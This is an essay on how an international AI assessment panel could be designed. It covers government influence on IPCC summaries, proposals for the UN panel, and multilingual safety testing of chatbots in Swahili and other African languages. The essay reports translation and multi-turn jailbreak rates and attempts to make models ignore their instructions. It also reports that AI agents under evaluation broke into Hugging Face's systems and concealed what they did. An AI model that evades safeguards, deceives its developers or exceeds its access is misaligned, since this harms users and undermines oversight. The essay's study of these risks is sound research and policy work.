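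These were the participants' judgements, and governments are not the only possible cause of low estimates. Bremer and Wagner's interviewees pointed out that some individual climate models had included the recent extremes in their range. But IPCC authors summarise many models together, which cuts off the most extreme results, and they tend to favour more certain findings. Bommasani similarly argues that seeking consensus can play down extreme outcomes, which are the AI risks experts disagree about most. An AI panel could therefore still underestimate risks even if it kept governments away from its text. It would need to report the worst plausible cases and minority views separately.

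Crippa and Bayer have better evidence of political influence, though of a different kind. They studied the 4,954 written comments that governments made on the draft summary of the 2022 mitigation report before the approval session. They excluded editorial remarks, comments from the EU, and comments that made several points or concerned several passages, which left 3,646. For each of these, research assistants compared the text before and after revision and recorded whether the authors had changed it in response and whether they had deleted anything. Because every passage in the summary cites the chapters it is based on, Crippa and Bayer could also work out what share of the responsible authors worked in the commenting country.

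The authors changed the text in response to 31% of comments and deleted something in response to 8%. For American comments, the figures were 37% and 12%. This difference alone shows little, because a rich country may have both more authors and better-staffed ministries. Crippa and Bayer therefore tested whether the same government's comments had more effect on passages where more of the authors worked in its country, after accounting for passages that changed a lot regardless of who commented.

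A country's comments were more likely to lead to a change when more of the responsible authors came from that country, and the effect was strongest for authors employed by universities. The predicted chance of a change was 43% when none of the responsible authors was an academic from the commenting country, and 63% when about a third were. The predicted chance of a deletion rose from 4% to 8%, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

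Authors who worked for ministries, companies and other non-research employers showed no clear favouritism, which counts against the idea that governments give their scientists orders. Crippa and Bayer suspect that academics are thinking of their careers, because governments hand out prestigious appointments and decide which research areas get money. But a country with leading experts on energy demand may also have officials who write better comments on it. Crippa and Bayer controlled for a comment's length, readability and vocabulary, but not for whether it was right.

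Crippa and Bayer also ran an experiment, which did not reproduce the effect. They gave 167 IPCC authors made-up draft statements with made-up government comments, and labelled half the comments as coming from the author's own country. The IPCC authors were no more likely to accept comments with that label. Crippa and Bayer suggest that people are more careful when they decide alone, with no full report to justify their choice, than when they work in a team. This is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

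The study gives reasonable evidence that national ties affected one summary, but it does not establish that the changes made the summary less accurate or made the risks look smaller. Countries with few or no authors could also have influence, as Belgium and Saint Lucia did.

Because the study concerns written comments, its findings also apply to a panel that lets governments comment but lets the authors decide the final text, as Kari De Pryck suggested for antimicrobial resistance. Crippa and Bayer could do the study only because the IPCC publishes the comments it receives and its authors' affiliations. An AI panel that invites comments from governments should publish both too, so that outsiders can check for favouritism.

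### The two-report proposal

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed using separate reports to provide legitimacy and knowledge. Their paper followed a July meeting on the future of AI assessment, where the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had brought experts together. The paper, which not every contributor endorsed in full, started from the view that no single body could meet all the demands on it. Governments would want a broad report because many fear missing AI's benefits more than its risks. But a broad report is slow to write and hard to keep coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed research would make a report more rigorous but exclude the newest evidence from companies.

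The UN and its member states would produce the first report together over several years, much as the IPCC does. It would cover benefits as well as risks, with working groups on different subjects so that countries at every level of AI development would find something useful. Pouget and colleagues valued the negotiations themselves, because the officials taking part would also be making AI policy at home and in other international forums. They accepted that negotiating would make the report slower and less independent.

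A second report would appear at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics from several countries would control the text, and governments might only endorse the list of questions. This would leave the academics free to deal with companies, judge unreviewed research, and describe possible futures that governments might fight over.

Pouget and colleagues wanted the two groups to cooperate without depending on each other. The UN could formally request the yearly report as a source, and the groups could share advisers and hold joint events. But if the yearly report had to wait for the UN's, it would be late, and if the UN relied on it alone, some governments might feel shut out. They noted that a good report can be influential without a formal link. The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned on the economics of climate change and published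 in 2006, influenced UN work on its merits.

#### Lessons from biodiversity and radiation

The proposal also drew on two other scientific bodies. One was IPBES, the UN-backed biodiversity panel. Its member governments help set the scope of each assessment and approve its summary, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. IPBES forms working groups as needed and uses Indigenous knowledge and unreviewed reports more than the IPCC does. Pouget and colleagues thought this flexibility had made IPBES somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy.

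The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, gives governments a smaller role. They supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but do not approve the reports. The General Assembly passes resolutions acknowledging the results. Pouget and colleagues thought this would work less well for AI, because AI changes quickly while radiation science is fairly stable. AI also affects most countries' economies and security, whereas UNSCEAR has scientists from only 31 countries and does not address economic benefits or safety standards.

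#### Who could host the yearly report

Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts. By "robust" they meant able to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

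The safety institutes had technical staff and contacts in industry, but they were new, and only ten countries and the EU had promised to set one up. The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, had long experience with yearly expert reports, but China was not a member. The International Science Council, which connects scientific organisations around the world, was the most independent but often raised its money one project at a time. Pouget and colleagues called these ratings a first indication. They did not recommend that the UN host this report as well, though they thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most workable choice if there could be only one.

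### What governments built

The independent yearly report continued as the *International AI Safety Report*, though none of the three candidates took it over. It still focuses on advanced AI, and some people work on both the report and the UN panel, one of the links Pouget and colleagues had suggested.

The UN's half turned out very differently, because its panel reports every year instead of every few years and its findings, according to the FAQ, are "not subject to UN review or approval". The panel is closer to the radiation committee than to the IPCC, although Pouget and colleagues thought the committee was the less suitable model.

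Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, gives one explanation in the Council on Foreign Relations article. His bloc wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts and some link to the panel through which they could give administrative guidance. Rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, but they could not agree on detailed principles for how it should work. They settled for a vague resolution that left its rules of procedure open.

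Oweke was a party to the dispute, but his account shows that making a panel independent of governments reduces the influence of countries with few AI experts. A ministry that cannot place a scientist on a panel of 40 can still send a delegate to a plenary. The panel could restore some of this influence by inviting written comments from every government and answering them publicly.

Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientific UN process might water down the treatment of AI risks and still fail to win political legitimacy. The first part of this warning looks wrong so far. In September 2026 the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), members found that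 current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control agents today.

A body that needed approval from 195 governments could hardly have published this within months, and the American government might well have contested it. But the panel's quick briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, as Oweke notes.

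### Do governments use what they helped to write?

The case for approval assumes that governments act on findings they have approved, and the IPCC's record gives this some support. Its first report, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention, and its fifth came shortly before the Paris Agreement. However, governments have accepted its findings much more readily than they have cut emissions, and some of Bremer and Wagner's interviewees were frustrated by how little had followed from their work. Approval seems to be better at settling disputes about the science than at getting governments to act.

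Pouget and colleagues' comparison with other bodies casts doubt on whether government approval explains the IPCC's influence. Governments also approve the biodiversity panel's summaries, yet it has not become as influential, and the radiation committee has kept its authority without such approval. The IPCC's influence may instead come from greater public attention to climate change and a stronger treaty process.

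It is too early to say whether governments will act on what they heard from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has tried to reach them. More than 30 of its members were due to attend the Geneva Dialogue, according to the panel, and it timed its September brief for the week when world leaders gathered in New York. A better test will come in 2027, when the New York session coincides with a UN review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the panel. If negotiators there start from the panel's findings, they will be using a text they did not approve.

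In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) worries that the panel's definition of AI could also spread into laws. The definition builds on wording from the OECD and the EU, but Salvaggio argues that the panel's changes make the people who design and develop AI even less visible. A law based on it might overlook their responsibility. The preliminary report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, so the definition may matter less than Salvaggio fears. Still, the criticism is a reminder that 40 independent experts can make a political choice without any government asking them to.

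### A process run by researchers

Before the UN panel existed, Bommasani proposed that AI researchers themselves seek consensus through NeurIPS, the AI conference. Researchers already produced evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report* summarised it well, but he thought nobody had a proper process for agreeing on what it meant. NeurIPS had the reputation and the reach, with more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024.

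He proposed starting with cheap experiments. A standing group could work on disputed questions throughout the year, and the conference could create a special track for papers that try to resolve disagreements. It could also hold debates and survey researchers before and after them. He suggested topics including which tests of AI models regulators should trust and how to decide which models a law should cover. Some experts favour a threshold based on computing power, while others think such a threshold is a poor guide to risk.

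Some researchers would say that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, or that the field is too divided to agree on anything. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already publishes policy work, and that climate scientists also disagreed sharply before the IPCC's long process brought them closer. People who disagree about the future can still agree on what to measure.

Industry influence is a more serious problem. Bommasani acknowledges that companies are prominent among the conference's attendees, leaders and funders, and he thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could handle this. Those rules mostly stop people from judging work by their friends and colleagues. They would help less with a question in which thousands of attendees share a financial interest, such as whether a costly safety test is worth requiring.

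NeurIPS could supply a lot of technical knowledge but would probably struggle to gain legitimacy. Bommasani expects that a process AI scientists find convincing will also convince policymakers. But governments that wanted more say over a UN panel are unlikely to accept the conclusions of a conference in which they have no role, and some of their researchers cannot get visas to attend.

The surveys are the most promising part of the plan because they don't require anyone to agree. If organisers published the full spread of answers, broken down by employer and country, the UN panel could see how many researchers hold a minority view and whether company employees answer differently from everyone else.

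## Training, local testing centres and fair-partnership rules

Surveys and panel seats draw on existing expertise. Climate and health bodies have also tried to build expertise where it is scarce, through training programmes and local centres, and have adopted partnership rules so that researchers in poorer countries get credit for their work. AI risk assessment needs such measures at least as much. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that most governments depend on AI systems they cannot inspect or audit, because computing power, testing expertise and language data are mostly found where companies build AI.

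### What trainees can do when they get home

Training adds people who can do their own research, but it helps only if they have something to study at home, the money to study it, and a job that uses their skills. A new climate scientist in Kenya can download decades of weather records and the output of the main climate models for free. A new health scientist can survey patients or, with a grant and an ethics committee's approval, run a trial in a local hospital.

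Field epidemiology programmes meet these conditions unusually well. Trainees spend about two years investigating real outbreaks for their own health ministry, under experienced supervisors. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has helped set up many of them, says about 80% of graduates stay to work in their own countries. Nigeria started its programme in 2008, so when a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos in July 2014, the government could call on trainees and graduates to help trace nearly 900 contacts, which took about 18,500 visits. Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths, and WHO declared the country free of Ebola three months after the first case.

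The programme does not fully explain Nigeria's success, because the country also reused an emergency centre it had set up to fight polio. But the programme's trainees already worked for the health service, and they could visit contacts at home without asking a company for permission.

A newly trained AI evaluator could start on some work just as quickly. Surveying users, collecting reports of AI-assisted fraud and testing a released chatbot require little more than a subscription and some time. Experiments on the internals of an open-weight model also require rented chips. The evaluator can't examine the internals of a closed model without access, which training can't provide.

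Useful research doesn't always need a large computing budget. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 270 million parameters to recognise unsafe requests in ten African languages, and it performed about as well as some much larger models. A phone company or a hospital could probably afford to run a filter of that size. Many of the researchers belong to Masakhane, a network for research on African languages, though Azime and Alabi also work at a German university.

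Keeping trained people may be harder than training them. Developers can pay more than most universities, and they can hire someone in Nairobi without asking them to move. A government would probably get more from teaching people to design tests, handle statistics and judge answers in local languages than from teaching them to train large models, provided it also funds salaries and testing afterwards.

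### Testing a closed model in Swahili

Suppose a university team in Nairobi wants to know whether a closed model's safeguards work in Swahili. The team has the same black-box access as any other customer.

| Question | Can the team answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the model refuse harmful requests in Swahili as often as in English? | Yes, by sending the same requests in both languages |
| Does it also refuse harmless requests? | Yes, by adding harmless requests that look similar |
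| Do the safeguards hold in long conversations, or when people mix Swahili and English? | Yes, but this takes more of the speakers' time |
| Did the developer include Swahili in its safety training? | No, unless the developer shares its training records |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | Only partly, because a refusal can hide an ability |
| Would the developer notice misuse in Swahili? | No, because this depends on its internal monitoring |
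| How will its next model behave? | No, until the developer releases it or grants early access |

#### What earlier studies found

Translating a harmful request used to be an easy way around AI safeguards. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79% of them in at least one of these languages, compared with less than 1% in English.

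Developers have since closed much of this gap. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, on 47 translated requests. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 13% in Swahili. An earlier study measured 83% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili.

Marx and Dunaiski also tried 55 longer conversations, in which a user works towards a harmful request over several messages. These got past the safeguards much more often, but English was no safer than Swahili, with average harmful response rates of 73% in English and 62% in Swahili. The Swahili rate barely changed when a Swahili speaker corrected the translations and adapted the conversations. But they had only one Swahili translator and kept only the conversations that had been machine-translated well, so their results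 may not apply to everyday Swahili.

The best evidence for the Nairobi team comes from a larger test, *TukaBench*. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests from an existing English test and had native speakers correct machine translations of them. They then made a second version with African people, places and institutions, and added 343 requests that people in Nigeria wrote from scratch. Translators adapted these to each language's region, for example by replacing a Nigerian city with a Kenyan one.

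Across 16 models, the average refusal rate was 78% in English and 63% in six African languages, but the share of harmful answers rose only from 16% to 17%. Most of the difference came from answers that neither helped nor refused, usually because the model seemed not to understand. These rose from 6% to 20%. Counting only refusals would therefore greatly overstate the danger, and a low share of harmful answers might reflect confusion rather than safety.

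The averages also hide large differences between models. The table gives the number of harmful answers per 100 requests in English and Swahili.

| Model | English | Swahili | English, African setting | Swahili, African setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 9 | 23 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 11 | 17 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

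With only 100 requests in each set, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly weaker in Swahili, while Claude Opus 4.8, from the same developer, was not. The Nairobi team therefore has to test the model that Kenyans use. It also needs local prompts, because all five models gave more harmful answers when the requests had an African setting, even in English. The adapted requests tend to be more detailed than the originals, which may explain part of the increase.

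Azime and colleagues found a similar spread when they scored how well models handled safe and unsafe requests. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, scored highest, with 97 out of 100 in African languages and 99 in English. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old open-weight model, scored 32 in African languages and 76 in English. The exact scores should be treated with some caution because the AI model that graded the responses came from the same developer as GPT-5.6 Luna. If the pattern is right, safeguards are weakest in the small models that a Kenyan start-up with little money is most likely to run.

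#### What the test costs

Akinode and colleagues paid freelancers $0.50 to correct and adapt each translated prompt and $0.20 to grade each answer. The Nairobi team could use these rates to budget for the same 643 prompts, 100 of which are harmless.

| Task | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translate and adapt the prompts | 643 × $0.50 | about $320 |
| Have three people grade the Swahili answers | 643 × 3 × $0.20 | about $390 |
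| Have three people grade the English answers | 643 × 3 × $0.20 | about $390 |
| Total for one model | | about $1,100 |

Fees for using the model on so few questions would probably add tens of dollars at most. The researchers' salaries would cost far more than everything in the table.

The team could save money by using an AI model as the grader, but this works less well in languages with little training data. GPT-4.1's grades matched those of native speakers 80% of the time in Swahili and 57% in Amharic. The team could also save on translation by using the prompts that Akinode and colleagues have published. But developers can train on published prompts, so a model might score well only because it was trained on them.

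Even well-connected researchers have to economise. Azime and colleagues normally averaged each model's results over five versions of their instructions, but used only one version for paid models. They tested refusals on only some models because grading was expensive. Akinode and colleagues disclosed that they had free credits from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models they were testing. A team that pays for its own access can still have its account suspended for sending hundreds of harmful requests. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test safety in good faith.

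#### When the developer replaces the model

xAI withdrew Grok-3 and Grok-4 while Akinode and colleagues were still working, which left gaps in their results. The Nairobi team could reuse its prompts on a replacement model, but would have to pay about $770 to grade the new answers.

The old result may be badly out of date. Native Swahili speakers who graded answers to 50 harmful prompts judged 46% of GPT-4o's answers harmful, but only 16% of GPT-5.2's. A newer model can also give more harmful answers as its command of a language improves. On the African-written prompts in Amharic, Grok-3 gave an off-target answer half the time and a harmful one 13% of the time. For Grok-4.3, the figures were 27% and 18%.

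The test is therefore cheap to run once, but running it every year takes a regular budget and staff who stay. The team also needs someone to act on what it finds. A health ministry can withdraw a contaminated medicine, but the Nairobi team can only report the weakness to the developer unless the Kenyan government has made safety a condition of a contract or of selling in the country.

### Joint tests by national institutes

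Governments have already tried to share this kind of work. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments set up in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs. The network has since replaced "Safety" in its name with "Measurement, Evaluation and Science".

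Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint tests, the first two in November 2024 and February 2025, according to AISI. In the first, they tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on two testing platforms. The network drew lessons about method from this pilot, such as how differences between testers' procedures affect the results, and treated the model's performance as secondary.

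The second test covered safeguards in ten languages, and every member except the United States took part. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore's institute then ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and each participant graded the answers in one or more languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders accepted 85% of one model's answers on average and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, including in Japanese and Mandarin, which have plenty of training data. They were weakest against attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. In Swahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of these attempts.

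Kenya's graders noticed problems that a score would not show. Sometimes a model gave part of an illegal procedure in Swahili before saying that it was illegal, or promised to keep a secret word and revealed it in the same answer. The AI grader also made mistakes, such as recording no refusal in an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Each language had few graders, and the main results came from a single run, so these findings are better treated as leads to follow up than as firm measurements.

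The third test, with the same nine members, concerned AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language that could lead an agent to commit fraud or leak private information. Kenya wrote ten of them. One agent behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%. Both rates were much lower than in the conversation test, though the models and tasks were different. The agents were slightly safer in English overall, but no language was consistently safer.

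Agent tests also take much more work. Members had to translate the simulated tools as well as the tasks, and translation mistakes could make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to safety. AI graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Automated grading may therefore be least reliable in countries where a shortage of experts makes it most necessary.

There is no clear public evidence that a developer changed a model because of these tests. Vij and colleagues advise developers to train and test models on material originally written in each language. They do not say which model got which score, so readers can't check whether Google or Mistral later fixed a particular weakness. By June 2026 Akinode and colleagues were already testing Gemma 4, two generations after the model in the joint test. Naming the models and repeating the test on their successors would give developers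 more reason to respond.

The tests have been more useful for learning how to test. Members now have shared prompts, grading instructions and a guide for outside evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), which covers how to run an evaluation, track its results and find mistakes in it. According to AISI's summary, France's institute advises evaluators with little money to first identify which decision the results could change, and to start with a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

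African governments are planning more centres. Kenya is to lead an African AI safety initiative, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that Eswatini's standards authority and a partner opened a centre in October and proposed a laboratory to test AI systems against local conditions. Both are too new to judge. Whether they find anything useful will depend on having a budget for repeated tests, staff who stay, and a regulator or developer who responds to their reports.

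### Credit, pay and the right to publish

Local testers can do much of the work in a study with little say in it. Health researchers call the worst cases "parachute research", in which visitors collect samples or data and publish at home, giving local colleagues little credit. Bethany Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues examined 7,100 papers on health in Africa from 2014 to 2016. People based in the country under study made up 53% of first authors, but only 23% when the team included someone from a top American university.

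Fair-authorship codes try to change this, and they can work in health because researchers need journals and funders. Some journals now ask teams that work in poorer countries how they involved and credited local researchers, and an editor who finds the answer inadequate can reject the paper. The European Commission applies a 2018 code of conduct for research in poorer settings to projects it funds, so a team that ignores the code could lose its grant.

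The codes have limits even there. A team can add a local name at the end without giving that person any influence. Medical journals also usually require an author to contribute to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve it and take responsibility for it, so a nurse who collected every sample may not qualify.

The same approach can work for academic papers on AI. Azime and colleagues paid annotators more than their countries' average daily wage and thanked them by name, but did not list them as authors. Kenya's participants received more credit in the joint tests. The reports list them as contributors, and Kenya's institute wrote its own account of the Swahili results.

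Much of the evidence on frontier models appears in system cards and other company reports, which don't need a journal's acceptance or outside funding. A developer could hire 50 Kenyan testers and publish one reassuring sentence about its model's behaviour in Swahili without mentioning them. Assessors who use the report could ask who did the tests and under what terms, but they could hardly ignore important evidence just because the testers were badly treated.

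A contract could do some of what an editor does in health. For local testers, it could include:

- credit by name for those who want it;
- a right to publish their findings after a fixed delay, so that the developer can repair a weakness first;
- a written account of what the developer changed in response;
- access to the next model, with pay for testing it;
- warnings and psychological support for people who have to read violent or sexual material.

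Data workers mostly label examples and don't write research, so pay, support and freedom to describe their working conditions would matter more for them than authorship. They would also need an exception to their confidentiality agreements that lets them tell an assessor about a safety problem.

A contract is stronger than an authorship code in one respect, because a tester can sue a company for breaking it. Kenyan courts have shown some willingness to hear such disputes. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators to sue Meta there, although a contractor had employed them. But a contract protects only testers who got the right clauses into it, and freelancers who need the work cannot demand good terms when developers can hire elsewhere. An authorship code also protects people who never had a chance to negotiate.

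Governments could help by writing standard terms, as WHO's members did for flu samples, and insisting on them in their own deals with developers. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, reports that Kenya and Anthropic agreed in September to cooperate on responsible AI and research. Terms for local testers would fit well in such an agreement.

### Would a few strong centres be enough?

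Some of the most serious AI risks are the same everywhere. Instructions for making a pathogen are as dangerous in Nairobi as in London, and a model that deceives its developer does so wherever its users live. A few strong centres can afford to test for these dangers properly, and developers are more likely to trust them with unreleased models. A small country that sets up its own institute could repeat a test that Britain has already done, with worse access to the model.

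This is a good argument against building a biological-weapons testing laboratory in every capital. The argument is weaker for safeguards, because an attacker can choose the language. Someone in London with a translation tool can send a request in Yoruba, and in one of the tests by Akinode and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 58 of 100 requests in Yoruba and two of 100 in English. AI graders are unreliable in Yoruba, so the true figure could be very different. But a gap that size would concern people far outside Nigeria, and a strong centre that tests only in English could miss it.

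The centre could hire Yoruba speakers. Akinode and colleagues found theirs on a freelancing website while working mostly from Canada. Language alone is therefore a reason to pay local testers and listen to them, but not necessarily to build a local institute.

The case for local institutions rests more on how people use AI and how well they can defend themselves. The harm from a fraud depends on whether victims can reverse a mobile payment, and the harm from a pathogen depends partly on how soon a hospital laboratory would recognise it. An evaluator in London can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but cannot easily find out how much harm the attack would do in Kenya.

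Countries can also share some of this work. Swahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so one regional centre could test each new model's safeguards in Swahili for all three, while each country's health and finance ministries check their own defences.
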